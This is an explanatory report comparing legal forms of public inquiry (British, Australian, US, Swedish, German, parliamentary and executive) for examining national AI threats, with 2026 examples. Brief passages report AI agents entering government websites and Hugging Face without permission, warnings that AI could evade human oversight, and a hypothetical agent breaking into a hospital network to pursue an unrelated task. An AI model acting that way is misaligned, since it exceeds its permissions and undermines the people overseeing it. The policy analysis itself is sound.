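# Designing a public inquiry into national AI threats and mitigation measures

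## What a public inquiry is and why several now examine AI

A public inquiry is a temporary official body that gathers evidence on a matter of public concern and reports in public. British inquiries have dealt with transport accidents, fires, outbreaks of disease, mismanaged pension funds and the decision to go to war. In Britain, the term means an investigation that a minister sets up and an independent body conducts, according to *Public inquiries*, an explainer from the Institute for Government, a London think tank. Elsewhere, royal commissions (independent inquiries that the executive formally appoints), panels of experts and committees of legislators do similar work. A definition that covers all of these suits AI better, because parliaments ran most of the inquiries into it in 2026.

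Governments are using public inquiries more often. Ministers across the UK have launched 63 since 2005, compared with 41 in the twenty years before that, and in January 2026 the number running or announced reached 27, the highest ever. Nearly all of them examine something that has already gone wrong. AI is an unusual subject for an inquiry because the harms that worry people most have not happened.

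### The three tasks

An inquiry can find out what happened, judge an ongoing problem, or propose policy. Most do some of each. Jason Beer, a barrister whom the Institute for Government calls the country's leading authority on inquiries, says an inquiry answers three questions: what happened, why it happened and who is to blame, and what can prevent it from happening again.

Emma Ireton, a legal scholar at Nottingham Law School, sorts inquiries by their main purpose instead. Forensic inquiries reconstruct particular events, often to identify wrongdoing. Policy inquiries, the most common kind, look for the systemic failures that allowed a problem to arise, and draw lessons. Truth-telling inquiries acknowledge past harms and correct the record. Ireton's policy category covers both judging what is wrong and proposing remedies. These two tasks are worth separating for AI, because a committee can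 correctly identify a gap in the law and still propose a poor way to fill it.

Beer's last question assumes that there is an "it", a specific event to examine, and part of the AI problem has one. In 2026 it emerged that experimental models of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had entered Australian government websites without permission, including a portal with statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. UA.News' *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies*, a summary of reporting by the broadcaster ABC, adds that OpenAI took several months to identify the problem and inform the government. What the models did and why the warning came so late are questions of fact, which an inquiry can answer from logs, emails and witnesses. Whether the government would hear about the next case sooner is a judgement about current law and practice, and what companies should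 have to report, and by when, is a question of policy. If an inquiry recommended a reporting deadline without first establishing the facts, it would be guessing at the cause of the delay.

The rest of the problem lies in the future. An inquiry cannot call witnesses to a catastrophe that has not occurred, so it has to work from indirect evidence, such as tests of models, near misses, testimony from people who build the systems, and experts' estimates, all of which can be disputed. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, complained in September that people who put the chance of human extinction at, say, 10 per cent are passing off a gut feeling as a measurement, according to CityNews' *As the debate over AI’s safety rages on around the world* (2026). Gomez has a commercial interest in the outcome of the debate, but the objection to false precision is fair. An inquiry can still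 examine the risk of extinction, and it can make people who offer such numbers give their reasons in public.

Ireton argues that too many British inquiries try to be forensic, policy-making and truth-telling in equal measure, and so become huge and legalistic, and that ministers should settle on one primary purpose at the start. Completed British inquiries launched since 1990 took just over three years on average. A report on AI that took that long would describe models that hardly anyone still used. An inquiry into AI threats should therefore probably be a policy inquiry first, and investigate incidents only as far as needed to draw lessons. Ireton allows for this, since separate modules of one inquiry can work in different ways, and quotes Brian Leveson, the judge who led the inquiry into the British press, who told a House of Lords committee that evidence should be "sufficient to support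 the process rather than exhaustive".

An inquiry can lean too far that way. In *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, Zoë Baird (2026) sets four questions for an American commission: what the federal government's role and capabilities should be, what developers and deployers owe, how information should flow, and which alliances matter most. None of these questions is about what happened in a particular incident, so a commission with that mandate would have to take the companies' own accounts largely on trust.

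### Threat, vulnerability, risk and mitigation measure

Inquiries, ministries and newspapers use these words loosely, so an example helps to distinguish them. Suppose an AI agent breaks into a hospital's computer system. An agent is an AI model that can use tools, such as a web browser or a command line, to carry out a multi-step task without a person approving each step.

A threat is an actor, system or event that could cause serious harm to a country. Here, the threat is the agent and anyone who directs it. The harm could become national because the agent could try the same thing at every hospital that runs the same software. A vulnerability is a weakness that lets a threat cause harm, such as an old server missing a security update or a single password that opens both the appointment book and the pharmacy records.

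Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. In an invented example, if a break-in has a 1 in 20 chance of happening each year and would cancel 400 operations, the expected loss is 20 operations a year (0.05 × 400). An attack with a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year that would cancel 20,000 operations across the country has the same expected loss. Few health ministers would treat the two cases alike, which is a good reason to state likelihood and severity separately before multiplying them.

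A mitigation measure is an action that makes a harm less likely or less severe. Installing the update makes the break-in less likely. Keeping copies of patient records offline gets the wards working again sooner, though it does not stop the agent. The hospital can take both measures itself. Measures that act on the agent, such as a rule that developers must keep models under test away from the open internet, are mostly up to the developer and the government of the country where it is based. A country without large AI companies of its own therefore has less control over them. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a British parliamentary report, points out that American and Chinese firms, beyond the reach of British law, develop most of the advanced models.

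### Frontier AI and loss of control

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a model at the frontier in January may be unremarkable by December. Because these models have many uses, lawmakers struggle to regulate them sector by sector. A model that drafts a hospital's discharge letters may also be able to find security flaws in the hospital's server, so separate rules for medical and banking software do not cover everything the model can do.

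The imaginary break-in could happen in two ways. A criminal could tell the agent to do it, which is misuse, an old problem with a new tool. Or someone could give the agent an unrelated task, and it could enter the hospital's system as a means to that end. The second case can become loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside human direction and people cannot readily stop or correct it. Both conditions are necessary, so an agent that enters a hospital network on its own but stops when an engineer shuts it down does not meet the definition.

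Security officials have begun to take seriously the risk that AI could escape human control. In a House of Lords debate on 8 January 2026, Lord Fairfax of Cameron asked for the government's response to a warning from the head of MI5, the domestic security service, about AI systems "which may evade human oversight and control" (Hansard, 2026). The head of MI5 had called these potential future risks. By the end of November, the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests AI models, had gone further in a letter to the prime minister. According to UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*, which summarises reporting by Politico, the institute wrote that AI capabilities could outpace people's ability to control them, and that there is no reliable evidence that existing safety methods are enough for substantially more powerful systems. The institute was describing a lack of evidence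 rather than predicting disaster.

### What an inquiry can add

The case for a public inquiry, rather than a study by a ministry, a regulator or a panel of professors, rests partly on independence. British ministers choose the chair of a public inquiry and have the power to remove the chair or end the inquiry, but no minister has ever used that power, according to the Institute for Government.

In the autumn of 2026, the White House set up a task force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, and gave it 120 days to report. According to Fakti.bg's *Белият дом създаде група за рисковете и бъдещето на ИИ*, a Bulgarian digest of American press reports, its charter calls for plans against threats from advanced AI and includes avoiding excessive regulation as an aim. Such a group may do useful work, but it is badly placed to settle whether a given regulation is excessive. The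 British government's new AI committee, which Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced in November, is also part of the government whose policy is in question.

An inquiry can also take evidence in public, which lets people outside government hear what a minister could perhaps learn from private briefings. On 13 October the British parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee heard former employees of OpenAI and its rival Anthropic explain why they had left over safety concerns. The committee put that testimony directly to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and then questioned the AI Security Institute and senior officials. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, said afterwards that the officials had admitted the government had not decided how or when it would act (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *House of Commons Committee opens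 major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026).

Inquiries by legislators can also produce agreement between parties, which a ministry cannot do alone. Australia's federal committee on AI began as an opposition proposal, and the Liberal Party of Australia's *Establishment of a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* welcomed the government's support for it. The committee's Labor chair and Liberal deputy chair both signed the early advice it sent to the prime minister in October. Laws on frontier AI will need amending for years, and a measure backed by both parties has a better chance of surviving a change of government.

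The last advantage of an inquiry is that it can look across departments. The hospital break-in would concern the health ministry, the cyber security agency, the data protection regulator and the police, but each would see only its own part. Britain's Joint Committee on Human Rights found that many regulators share responsibility for AI and no single body coordinates them. Not every inquiry has this breadth, however. A committee that shadows one department tends to stay close to that department's business, and a legislature can split the subject among its committees as badly as a government can among its departments. In Canada, so many committees were studying AI by 1 December that members of several parties showed interest in a single standing committee for it, according to Legree (2026) in *MPs consider creating House committee on AI as tech dominates Parliament's agenda*.

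### What an inquiry cannot do

An inquiry cannot make law. Its recommendations are not binding, as the law firm Pinsent Masons notes in a guide to the British system, so governments and other bodies can choose whether to carry them out. An inquiry also cannot decide civil or criminal liability. If one found that a developer had ignored warnings before its agent entered the hospital, a patient who was harmed would still have to sue, and prosecutors would still have to prove a crime. An inquiry and a prosecution can also interfere with each other, because witnesses who fear prosecution may be unable to give evidence without incriminating themselves.

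Ireton describes inquiries as part of the political system, with an advisory role. Politicians tend to blur this role, and Ireton lists promises that ministers should never make about inquiries, including that an inquiry "will deliver justice". An inquiry's form determines whether it can compel witnesses and documents, but even the strongest form can only give advice.

Public inquiries are also slow. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) concedes that no report can keep pace with the changes AI brings, and mentions many high-profile developments since the committee stopped taking evidence. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee has responded by keeping its inquiry open and publishing a series of reports, which seems sensible, though it makes the inquiry less clearly temporary. Baird proposes starting some safeguards at once, such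 as independent reviewers inside the companies, while the commission works on the rest. Without measures like these, a government can use an inquiry to justify waiting.

### The inquiries of 2026

These are the main inquiries into AI that opened, took evidence or reported during the year:

- January, United Kingdom: the House of Commons Treasury Committee reported on AI in financial services and judged that the government, the Bank of England and the financial regulator were not doing enough, as summarised by Deschamps Marquis (2026), in *The UK Treasury Committee Disagrees With Regulators’ Approach To Artificial Intelligence*.
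- 21 February, France: the government launched an expert commission on the risks of generative AI to the public, with a report due in May, according to Clubic's *Le gouvernement mandate psychiatres et addictologues pour enquêter sur les risques* (2026); the nine experts delivered 18 recommendations on 10 November, after 55 hearings, according to AFP's *IA générative* (2026).
- 23 March, Canada: the House of Commons industry committee took evidence on AI policy, one of several Canadian committees at work on the subject, as described by a witness, Geist (2026), in *Setting Canada’s AI Policy Priorities*.
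- 20 August, Australia: both houses of the federal parliament set up the Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, with a report due by 30 November, according to Webb, Newcomb and colleagues (2026), in *From patchwork to playbook*; Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026) counts 46 recommendations in the final report.
- 14 September, United Kingdom: the Joint Committee on Human Rights ended an inquiry begun in July 2025 and called for an AI bill and a new regulator.
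- 1 October, South Australia: the state appointed the chair of a royal commission on AI, which is due to report in mid-2027, according to the South Australian Government (2026).
- 13 October, United Kingdom: the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee opened its long-term inquiry, and on 18 November it published a first report that names ten gaps in the country's arrangements for AI safety.

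The events usually credited with prompting this activity came in the second half of the year. Over the summer OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, an AI company, according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*. News of the Medicare portal followed. In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, accused the two companies of gambling with people's lives. Days later the heads of both companies said development should slow down. Members of the German Bundestag cited the break-ins in a debate on 25 September, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Debatte im Bundestag* (2026). In October MI5 gave a new warning about hostile actors' interest in using AI for attacks and biological weapons.

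The dates only partly fit that story. Only one of the listed inquiries, the British business committee's, was first announced after Coxon spoke out, and its chair cited whistleblowers' warnings as one of the reasons for it. The others were already under way or planned. South Australia's premier announced the royal commission in August, straight after a trip to Silicon Valley during which he signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI. techAU's *South Australia launches Royal Commission into AI* (2026) described the timing as surprising, since royal commissions usually follow a failure. The autumn's alarm changed the focus of existing inquiries more than it prompted new ones. Australia's federal committee, for example, had a mandate ranging from copyright to living standards, but its first advice to the prime minister, in October, put independent audits of frontier AI companies near the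 top.

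## The legal forms an inquiry can take in different countries

The inquiries of 2026 took several legal forms. Australia's federal parliament appointed a committee of its own members, South Australia chose a royal commission, and the White House put together a task force of officials. An inquiry's form determines who picks the members, whether they can demand a company's internal records, who can shut the inquiry down, and whether anyone has to answer its report.

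### The British statutory inquiry

Under the Inquiries Act 2005, any UK government minister can set up a statutory inquiry. Ministers in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland have the same power, but only for matters within their remit, so a UK government minister would have to set up an inquiry into national AI threats. The minister appoints the chair and any other panel members, writes the terms of reference after consulting the chair, and announces the appointments and terms to parliament. The panel can use its legal powers only within those terms.

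The panel as a whole must have the expertise the subject demands. The minister must also avoid appointing people whose direct interests or close associations could reasonably cast doubt on the panel's impartiality. These rules conflict for AI, since many people who understand frontier models best have worked for the companies that build them. One way to address this is to appoint assessors, experts who help the panel without being members of it.

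The chair can order people to give evidence, on oath if necessary, and to produce documents or "any other thing" for inspection or testing. In the earlier example of an AI agent that breaks into a hospital, the chair could summon the engineer who ran the agent and demand its logs. "Any other thing" may be broad enough for the chair to demand a copy of the model from its developer for testing, though the drafters in 2005 were presumably thinking of physical objects. Witnesses can withhold whatever they could withhold in a civil court case, such as legal advice.

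Refusing to comply without a reasonable excuse is an offence, but the maximum penalty is less than a year in prison and a fine of £1,000, a trivial sum for an AI company. The chair can also take a refusal to the High Court, which can enforce the demand as if the case had begun there. Chairs seldom need to go that far. According to the government's explanatory notes to the Inquiries Act 2005, people had complied with the vast majority of informal requests from past inquiries.

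A bill now in the House of Lords would require public authorities and officials to assist inquiries with candour or face prosecution. According to Mondaq's *The Hillsborough Law Bill*, the duty could also cover private companies that supply services to a public authority under a direct contract. A company whose AI model ran part of the benefits system could therefore be covered, but a developer with no British public contracts probably would not be, unless it had health and safety responsibilities connected to the incident.

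Hearings are public by default. The minister or the chair can close them, or keep documents secret, to prevent damage to national security or the disclosure of commercially sensitive information. Both grounds would come up often in an inquiry into AI. The same exceptions apply to the final report, which the minister must otherwise publish in full and lay before parliament.

The minister can end the inquiry at any time, after consulting the chair and giving parliament reasons, but can suspend it only to make way for another investigation or for court proceedings. The act sets no time limit. A House of Lords committee that studied the system in 2024 found that recently completed inquiries had taken nearly five years on average, longer than the average since 1990. The chair can publish interim reports, which an AI inquiry would need.

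Nobody is required to respond to the inquiry's report. According to Wired-Gov's *Parliamentary Committees and Public Enquiries*, the Lords committee complained that a government can reject recommendations without giving reasons, and that nobody systematically checks whether it carries out the ones it accepts.

### The "particular events" problem

The act's first section is awkward for an inquiry into AI. Its wording, which Parliament has kept since 2005, lets a minister use the act only where "particular events have caused, or are capable of causing, public concern", or where the public is concerned that particular events may have occurred. The words "capable of causing" refer to the public's reaction, so they cover events that will worry people once they hear of them. On a natural reading, both halves of the test concern things that have already happened or that people fear have happened,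 which would exclude an AI system that might escape human control in 2029.

The test can arguably be read more generously. It depends on what "appears" to the minister, and judges would probably be slow to second-guess that. The explanatory notes to the Inquiries Act 2005 also state that the section allows for inquiries, like some in the past, into concerns that something had failed to happen or that systems had not operated properly. A minister could try to treat the government's lack of preparation as the failure, for instance the absence of any rule requiring developers to report an AI agent that escapes during testing.

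The notes support this less strongly than they appear to. Their example is the 2001 inquiry into the death of Victoria Climbié, an eight-year-old whom social workers, police and hospitals had failed to protect. People knew these systems had failed because a child had died, which makes the case different from a gap in the law that has not yet hurt anyone.

It would be safer to start from incidents that have occurred. In November 2026 hackers attacked the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham told MPs that they had used AI tools. LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* reports that he also said the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks that month than in the previous six months combined. An inquiry could establish how these attacks worked and recommend defences against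 worse ones, because the panel can make any recommendation it considers relevant to its terms of reference. The British inquiry into Covid-19 did something similar in its first report, which examined how well the country had prepared for a pandemic and recommended changes before the next one.

This approach suits some threats better than others. A future cyberattack is an obvious extension of the one in November. But if the chair ordered a developer to hand over research on whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, the company could ask a court to cancel the order, arguing that the research had nothing to do with the attack on the benefits system. So the act can probably support an inquiry into AI incidents and their lessons, but it is a poor basis for a general study of future threats that needs to compel evidence throughout.

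A minister who wants the broader study can set up a non-statutory inquiry, which requires neither an act of Parliament nor a triggering event. The government set one up in July 2026 into the death of Zane Gbangbola, a seven-year-old who died at home in 2014. It appointed the lawyer Sandie Okoro as independent chair and promised to respond publicly to any recommendations, according to Defra's *Non-Statutory Inquiry into death of Zane Gbangbola to be established* (2026). However, a non-statutory inquiry cannot compel anyone to give evidence. The government has accepted that ministers should consider an inquiry's legal basis case by case, as the barristers' chambers 2 Hare Court (2025) reported.

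A minister can later convert a non-statutory inquiry into a statutory one, with new terms of reference, but the conversion has to pass the same "particular events" test. Conversion would help if a serious incident happened halfway through a broad inquiry and witnesses refused to talk about it.

Britain could also appoint a royal commission under the Crown's residual powers. It would be free to examine events that may occur, but it could not compel evidence. The last royal commission Britain completed, on reform of the House of Lords, reported in 2000. The cleanest solution would be for parliament to amend the 2005 act to cover possible future events. The amendment would be short, though finding time for it in parliament could be harder than drafting it.

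### The Australian royal commission

Australia's federal Royal Commissions Act 1902 is broader than the British law. It lets the governor-general, acting on ministers' advice, order an inquiry into any matter connected with the peace, order and good government of the country, or with any federal power or public purpose. This clearly includes threats that have not yet materialised. Canada's Inquiries Act is similarly broad, so the British restriction is one parliament's choice rather than an inherent limit on inquiries.

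The government chooses the commissioners, often serving or retired judges, and sets the questions and the deadline in a document called letters patent. Commissioners can summon witnesses, question them under oath and demand documents, and refusing to comply is a crime. Some commissions can also ask a judge for a search warrant.

The biggest advantage of an Australian federal royal commission over a British inquiry is that it can generally make witnesses answer incriminating questions, which they could refuse to do in Britain. The commission can require an answer unless charges are already pending, but prosecutors cannot then use it as evidence against that witness. An engineer who had ignored warnings before an AI agent escaped would have to explain why. Giving up that evidence is worthwhile if the inquiry's main purpose is to prevent another escape.

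Governments often extend the deadline. They can also revoke a commission, though they rarely do. No statute requires them to respond to the report, but they normally publish a response.

Australian states can appoint royal commissions under their own laws, as South Australia did for AI in October 2026. The state can act on its commission's findings on schools, hospitals or policing. But defence, telecommunications and foreign relations are largely federal matters, so many recommendations the commission might make about national threats would be advice to the federal government.

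### Commissions created by the US Congress

The US Congress creates a commission by passing an act, which the president must sign unless two-thirds of both houses override a veto. The act sets the number of members, the questions, the budget and the deadline, and usually lets the leaders of both parties choose members in equal or nearly equal numbers. Most such commissions can hold hearings and request information from federal agencies. Few can issue subpoenas (legally binding orders to testify or produce documents), although the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 could. A commission normally closes on a date that the act sets, often a month or two after the final report. Neither Congress nor the president has to respond to the report unless the act requires it.

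Baird, who ran a private charity called the Markle Foundation and later advised the US commerce secretary on technology, proposed in October 2026 that Congress create such a commission for AI and give it six months to produce a first report. Its members would include the leaders of the congressional committees on technology, commerce and national security, former officials, independent experts, and representatives of public interest groups and companies, including AI developers.

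The people who build AI are themselves warning of catastrophe and asking for regulation, and Baird thinks this should end the debate about whether government needs to act. Congress and the president are far from agreement on how it should act. Baird argues that a commission would let people with different views explore them in depth and learn from one another, so that the new Congress could be ready to legislate by spring 2027. Baird points out that commissions helped the United States adapt after the Cold War and after 11 September, when government institutions no longer matched the threats they faced.

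The six-month timetable is hard to believe. Even if Congress had created the commission the day Baird's article appeared, six months would have run until late April. Congress would first have to pass the act, its leaders would have to choose members, and some members would need security clearances. Baird's own example of speed was a task force convened by the Markle Foundation in April 2002, not a congressional commission. Within six months, the task force designed a new way for intelligence agencies to share information. By Baird's account, the official commission took another 20 months to absorb those ideas into its findings.

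An industry's request for regulation also does not settle the matter. Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette company, supported the 2009 law that put tobacco under federal regulation, while competitors complained that the law would protect its lead. The AI companies' warnings may be sincere, and independent evidence supports some of them. But a commission should test such warnings, and giving developers seats makes that harder. Baird's proposal does not mention subpoenas, and without them the commission would depend on what the companies chose to show it.

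A plan is more likely to become law if the chairs of the relevant congressional committees have already signed it. But members of Congress would also bring to the inquiry the disagreements that have kept Congress from acting.

Finally, a commission could give Congress a reason to wait. Baird also wants immediate safeguards, but these would answer the objection only if Congress could agree on them. If it could, it might not need a commission to agree on the next ones. The proposal makes more sense for slower questions, such as which federal body should regulate AI and what an agreement with China should contain. Baird notes that the part of the Commerce Department that evaluates AI builds consensus standards and has no regulatory power. Whether to change that is a reasonable question for a bipartisan commission with a year or more to work.

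### The Swedish committee of inquiry

In Sweden, an inquiry is the normal first step towards a law. The government adopts terms of reference, called a directive, and appoints either a single investigator, often a judge or senior official, or a committee that may include members of parliament from several parties. Experts and a small secretariat support the investigator or committee. Under the Committees Ordinance, the investigator must estimate what the proposals would cost. The report usually contains draft legislation.

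A Swedish committee of inquiry works independently of the ministry, but the government can change its directive, extend its deadline or close it. Inquiries commonly last one or two years. A committee ordinarily has no power to compel witnesses. When Sweden investigated the conduct of its security services in 1999, parliament passed a separate act to regulate that commission's questioning of witnesses.

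After publication, the government sends the report to public agencies, local authorities, companies and other organisations for comment. Agencies must reply, the others may, and anyone else can send in an opinion uninvited. The government still does not have to propose a law, but by this point it has a text and written objections to it. That would be valuable for AI, where a phrase like "sufficiently dangerous model" needs a definition that engineers and courts can apply. The process works less well when the facts are not already available, because an investigator can request a company's test results but cannot compel the company to provide them.

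### The German Enquete commission

The Bundestag, the German parliament, can set up an Enquete commission to prepare decisions on broad and important subjects. It must do so if a quarter of its members demand one, so a large enough opposition can force an inquiry that the government does not want. This is not possible in any of the forms described so far. The parliamentary groups agree on the commission's members, who include legislators and outside experts. The experts can vote, and commission members who disagree with the report can attach their own opinions.

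An Enquete commission cannot compel witnesses, but Germany's parliamentary committees of investigation can, and they take evidence under rules similar to those of criminal procedure. The Bundestag thus separates two jobs that a British inquiry often combines. A committee of investigation would examine why officials learned of an AI incident so late, while an Enquete commission would consider how to regulate AI in ten years' time.

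The Bundestag set up an Enquete commission on AI in June 2018, with 19 legislators and 19 experts, led by the Social Democrat Daniela Kolbe. It divided much of the work among six groups, on the economy, the state, health, work and education, mobility, and the media. None of them focused mainly on threats to the country. Many of the meetings were closed to the public, which weakened one of the main arguments for a public inquiry. The commission delivered a final report of roughly 800 pages in October 2020.

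The report appeared about two years before ChatGPT, and the commission could not reasonably have been expected to foresee the details. But its six groups were organised by sector, which suited discussion of medical software and self-driving cars and left them less suited to considering general-purpose models, which cut across sectors. A new commission would do better to organise itself by type of threat and to publish short reports as it works.

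An Enquete commission must finish before the next election, because its mandate expires with the parliament that created it. The Bundestag debates the report, but the government has no legal duty to adopt or answer the recommendations.

### Parliamentary committees in Canada and Ireland

A committee of legislators is usually the quickest form because it often exists already. In Britain, the House of Commons science committee wrote to the AI minister on 4 September 2026 about the OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face in July. It asked what incidents companies had to report and whether voluntary commitments were still enough, and set a deadline of 18 September. The letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), also questioned how the chair of a public research agency could keep that post while working for Anthropic. A statutory inquiry would barely have had time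 to hire its lawyers in those two weeks, but the committee already existed and needed no minister to approve its questions.

Committees choose their own topics within limits the legislature sets, and members normally come from all the larger parties. British and Canadian committees can summon people and documents, but their powers to punish a refusal are old and rarely used, and foreigners can usually refuse to appear. An election ends a committee's work, although a new committee can pick it up. Governments have to respond to a committee's report, at least by custom. British departments normally reply within two months, and the Canadian House of Commons can require a response within 120 days.

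The ease of starting such an inquiry also produces duplication. In Canada, besides the industry committee in the House of Commons, at least three others examined AI in 2026:

- The House ethics committee was studying the challenges of AI and its regulation, under a motion of September 2025.
- The Senate social affairs committee had a mandate covering data governance, privacy, safety, and social effects, with a final report due by 31 December 2026.
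- The Senate human rights committee was studying AI's effects on human rights and economic security, especially for vulnerable groups.

All three have dealt with national threats, though none has them as its subject. In January, Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, the head of a Canadian non-profit on AI safety, told the ethics committee that smarter-than-human AI was the biggest threat to Canadians' safety, and asked for public hearings across the country. Committee member Michael Barrett replied that Parliament might first have to deal with harms already happening, such as sexual deepfakes of children (House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics, *Evidence*, 2026).

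In April, David Lie, a computer engineer at the University of Toronto, told the Senate human rights committee about a 2021 ransomware attack that forced hospitals in Newfoundland and Labrador to cancel surgery and chemotherapy. He also said that Anthropic had withheld a new model from the public because the model had found thousands of software vulnerabilities (Standing Senate Committee on Human Rights, *Evidence*, 2026). This was important evidence about a national threat, but the committee's main concern was work and vulnerable groups.

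The Standing Senate Committee on Social Affairs, Science and Technology published an interim report in 2026, after six meetings. The report recommended a comprehensive law with testing before release and an independent regulator. It deferred emergency planning for superintelligence (AI that surpasses human intelligence overall) to a later phase. Two members of the committee, Paulette Senior and Dawn Arnold, also sat on the human rights committee, which Senior chaired. Shared members can carry information between committees, but this is a haphazard way to assess the threats to a country.

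Ireland assigned AI to a single parliamentary committee with a time limit. *Orders of Reference and Establishment of Committees* (Committee on Standing Orders and Dáil Reform, April 2025) recommended this special committee alongside 17 committees that shadow government departments. Nine members of the Dáil, the lower house, sit on it with a group of senators. It must produce regular interim reports, and a final report within 24 months of its first public meeting. Other legislators can attend and speak but not vote.

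A single committee is easier for the public to follow, and a deadline makes it harder to neglect the subject. But the Irish committee's mandate is too wide for a threat inquiry. It has 13 tasks, including attracting investment, improving AI literacy in schools, writing guidelines for the public service and evaluating AI's environmental impact. One task covers cybersecurity, misinformation and job losses together. Cyber-defence belongs to the committee on defence and national security, so even Ireland has not assigned the whole subject to one committee. The AI committee can invite submissions and commission research, and it has most but not all of the standard powers of a departmental committee.

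Canada could combine the two approaches by letting its existing committees continue with their own topics and appointing a special committee, with a deadline, to examine only national threats. The special committee would need access to the evidence the others have already taken.

### Reviews run by the executive

A government can also set up a group of its own to examine the threats, without legislation. Its officials can see secret intelligence, and it can act on the findings the same day. The head of government chooses the group's members and can dissolve it, and the group usually does not have to answer to anyone outside government. Some of these groups do not count as public inquiries, because they take no evidence in public and need not publish a report.

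President Trump announced the White House task force on 4 October 2026 (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). Its 120-day deadline runs from 15 October, when it adopted its charter, so its work is due by about 12 February 2027. Jay Clayton chairs the task force, and its members include the vice president and the defense secretary. The president can extend it or move its functions to a government agency, according to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, which draws on Wall Street Journal reporting.

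At its first meeting, the task force commissioned a report from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. According to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, the report is to assess three areas of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other technology with both civilian and military uses, and the control and accountability of models. This division is sensible and much closer to that of a threat inquiry than the German commission's list of sectors.

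The task force is less convincing as an independent judge. It was chartered to strengthen the federal response under existing legal authority, and officials expect it to leave most risk management to industry, so it is unlikely to conclude that Congress should pass a strict new law. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and the president's former AI adviser, takes part in the task force from outside government and also co-chairs the council writing its risk report. He may well give good advice, but he helps produce both the assessment and the response to it. Clayton has already said that the risk of not being first in AI is high. He may be right, but that is one of the questions an open inquiry would examine.

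The British government's AI committee is a cabinet committee rather than an inquiry. Its members are ministers who meet in private and whose decisions bind the whole government. Burnham announced it on 30 November 2026 and will chair it. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* describes its purpose as unlocking the opportunities of AI while managing it safely. The committee can settle a dispute between the health ministry and the security services in an afternoon, which no inquiry can do. But it does not hold public hearings, and its minutes will probably stay secret for years.

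The reviews that Burnham ordered after the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions are closer to an inquiry. One is an urgent investigation into the cause. The department itself is to arrange an expert-led review of the lessons for the rest of government, and the country's most senior civil servant is to commission a rapid review of cyber defences in every department. These are the right first steps while systems may still be vulnerable. But the government still decides how much to publish about its own mistakes, so parliament should ask for the findings and press for a statutory inquiry if they look incomplete.

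### Choosing a form

No single form is fast, independent and backed by strong powers, so a government that wants all three would have to use more than one. The most practical combination is probably a parliamentary committee that starts at once and reports often, with a narrow statutory inquiry or royal commission for any serious incident that witnesses will not discuss voluntarily. A Swedish-style investigator could then turn the conclusions into draft law. The executive's own review should run alongside these, because servers will need fixing before the other inquiries finish.

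| Form | Who creates it | Who sits on it | What it can compel | Who can end it | How long it runs | Who must answer | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British statutory inquiry | A minister | Chair, with or without a panel | Witnesses, documents and objects | The minister, with reasons | No limit; often several years | Nobody | Establishing the facts of an AI incident |
| British non-statutory inquiry | A minister | Anyone the minister appoints | Nothing | The minister | No limit | Nobody, unless the government promises to | Studying future threats with willing witnesses |
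| Australian royal commission | The governor-general, on ministers' advice | Commissioners, often judges | Witnesses and documents, including most self-incriminating answers | The government | Fixed deadline, often extended | Nobody by law; governments usually respond | Incidents and future threats where witnesses resist |
| US congressional commission | Congress, by an act | Usually appointees of both parties | Whatever the act allows; rarely subpoenas | Congress, by a new act | Fixed in the act | Nobody, unless the act requires it | Agreement between parties on new institutions |
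| Swedish committee of inquiry | The government | One investigator or a committee | Ordinarily nothing | The government | Commonly one to two years | Agencies must comment; the government need not legislate | Turning a known problem into draft law |
| German Enquete commission | The Bundestag; a quarter of members can force it | Legislators and experts | Nothing | The Bundestag, or the end of its term | Up to one parliamentary term | Nobody; the Bundestag debates the report | Long-term policy with cross-party support |
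| Parliamentary committee | The legislature | Legislators | Witnesses and documents in many countries, with weak enforcement | The legislature, or an election | Weeks to years | The government, by rule or custom in many countries | Quick public questioning and continuing scrutiny |
| Executive review | The head of government or a minister | Ministers, officials and invited outsiders | Information from within government | Whoever created it | Often days to months | Nobody outside government | Urgent action and secret intelligence |

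## Writing the terms of reference and the timetable

An inquiry's legal powers extend only to matters within its terms of reference, so a royal commission on AI with strong powers and good commissioners might still never examine cyberattacks if its terms left them out. Peter Malinauskas, the premier of South Australia, announced the state's royal commission on AI in August 2026. Maddison and James report in *'Put people first'* that he said the terms of reference would be "equally as important" as the people who led it.

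### What the terms contain

Under British law, the minister need only set out what the inquiry is about, any particular facts the panel has to determine, and whether the panel is to make recommendations. Most governments add a purpose, a list of questions, some exclusions and a reporting date, and some ask for an interim report. Governments usually fix the budget separately.

Each of these choices limits what the inquiry can find. In the case of the AI agent that breaks into a hospital, an inquiry whose purpose is to propose policy has little reason to establish which engineer ignored which warning. If its question is how hospitals can use AI safely, witnesses will talk about staff training and purchasing, and nobody may mention the criminals who have been probing the hospital's server. Even if someone did, an exclusion for cyber security would end the discussion. A nine-month deadline favours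 a witness who is prepared to spend six of those months challenging the inquiry in court. A small budget may pay for hearings but not for engineers to test the model.

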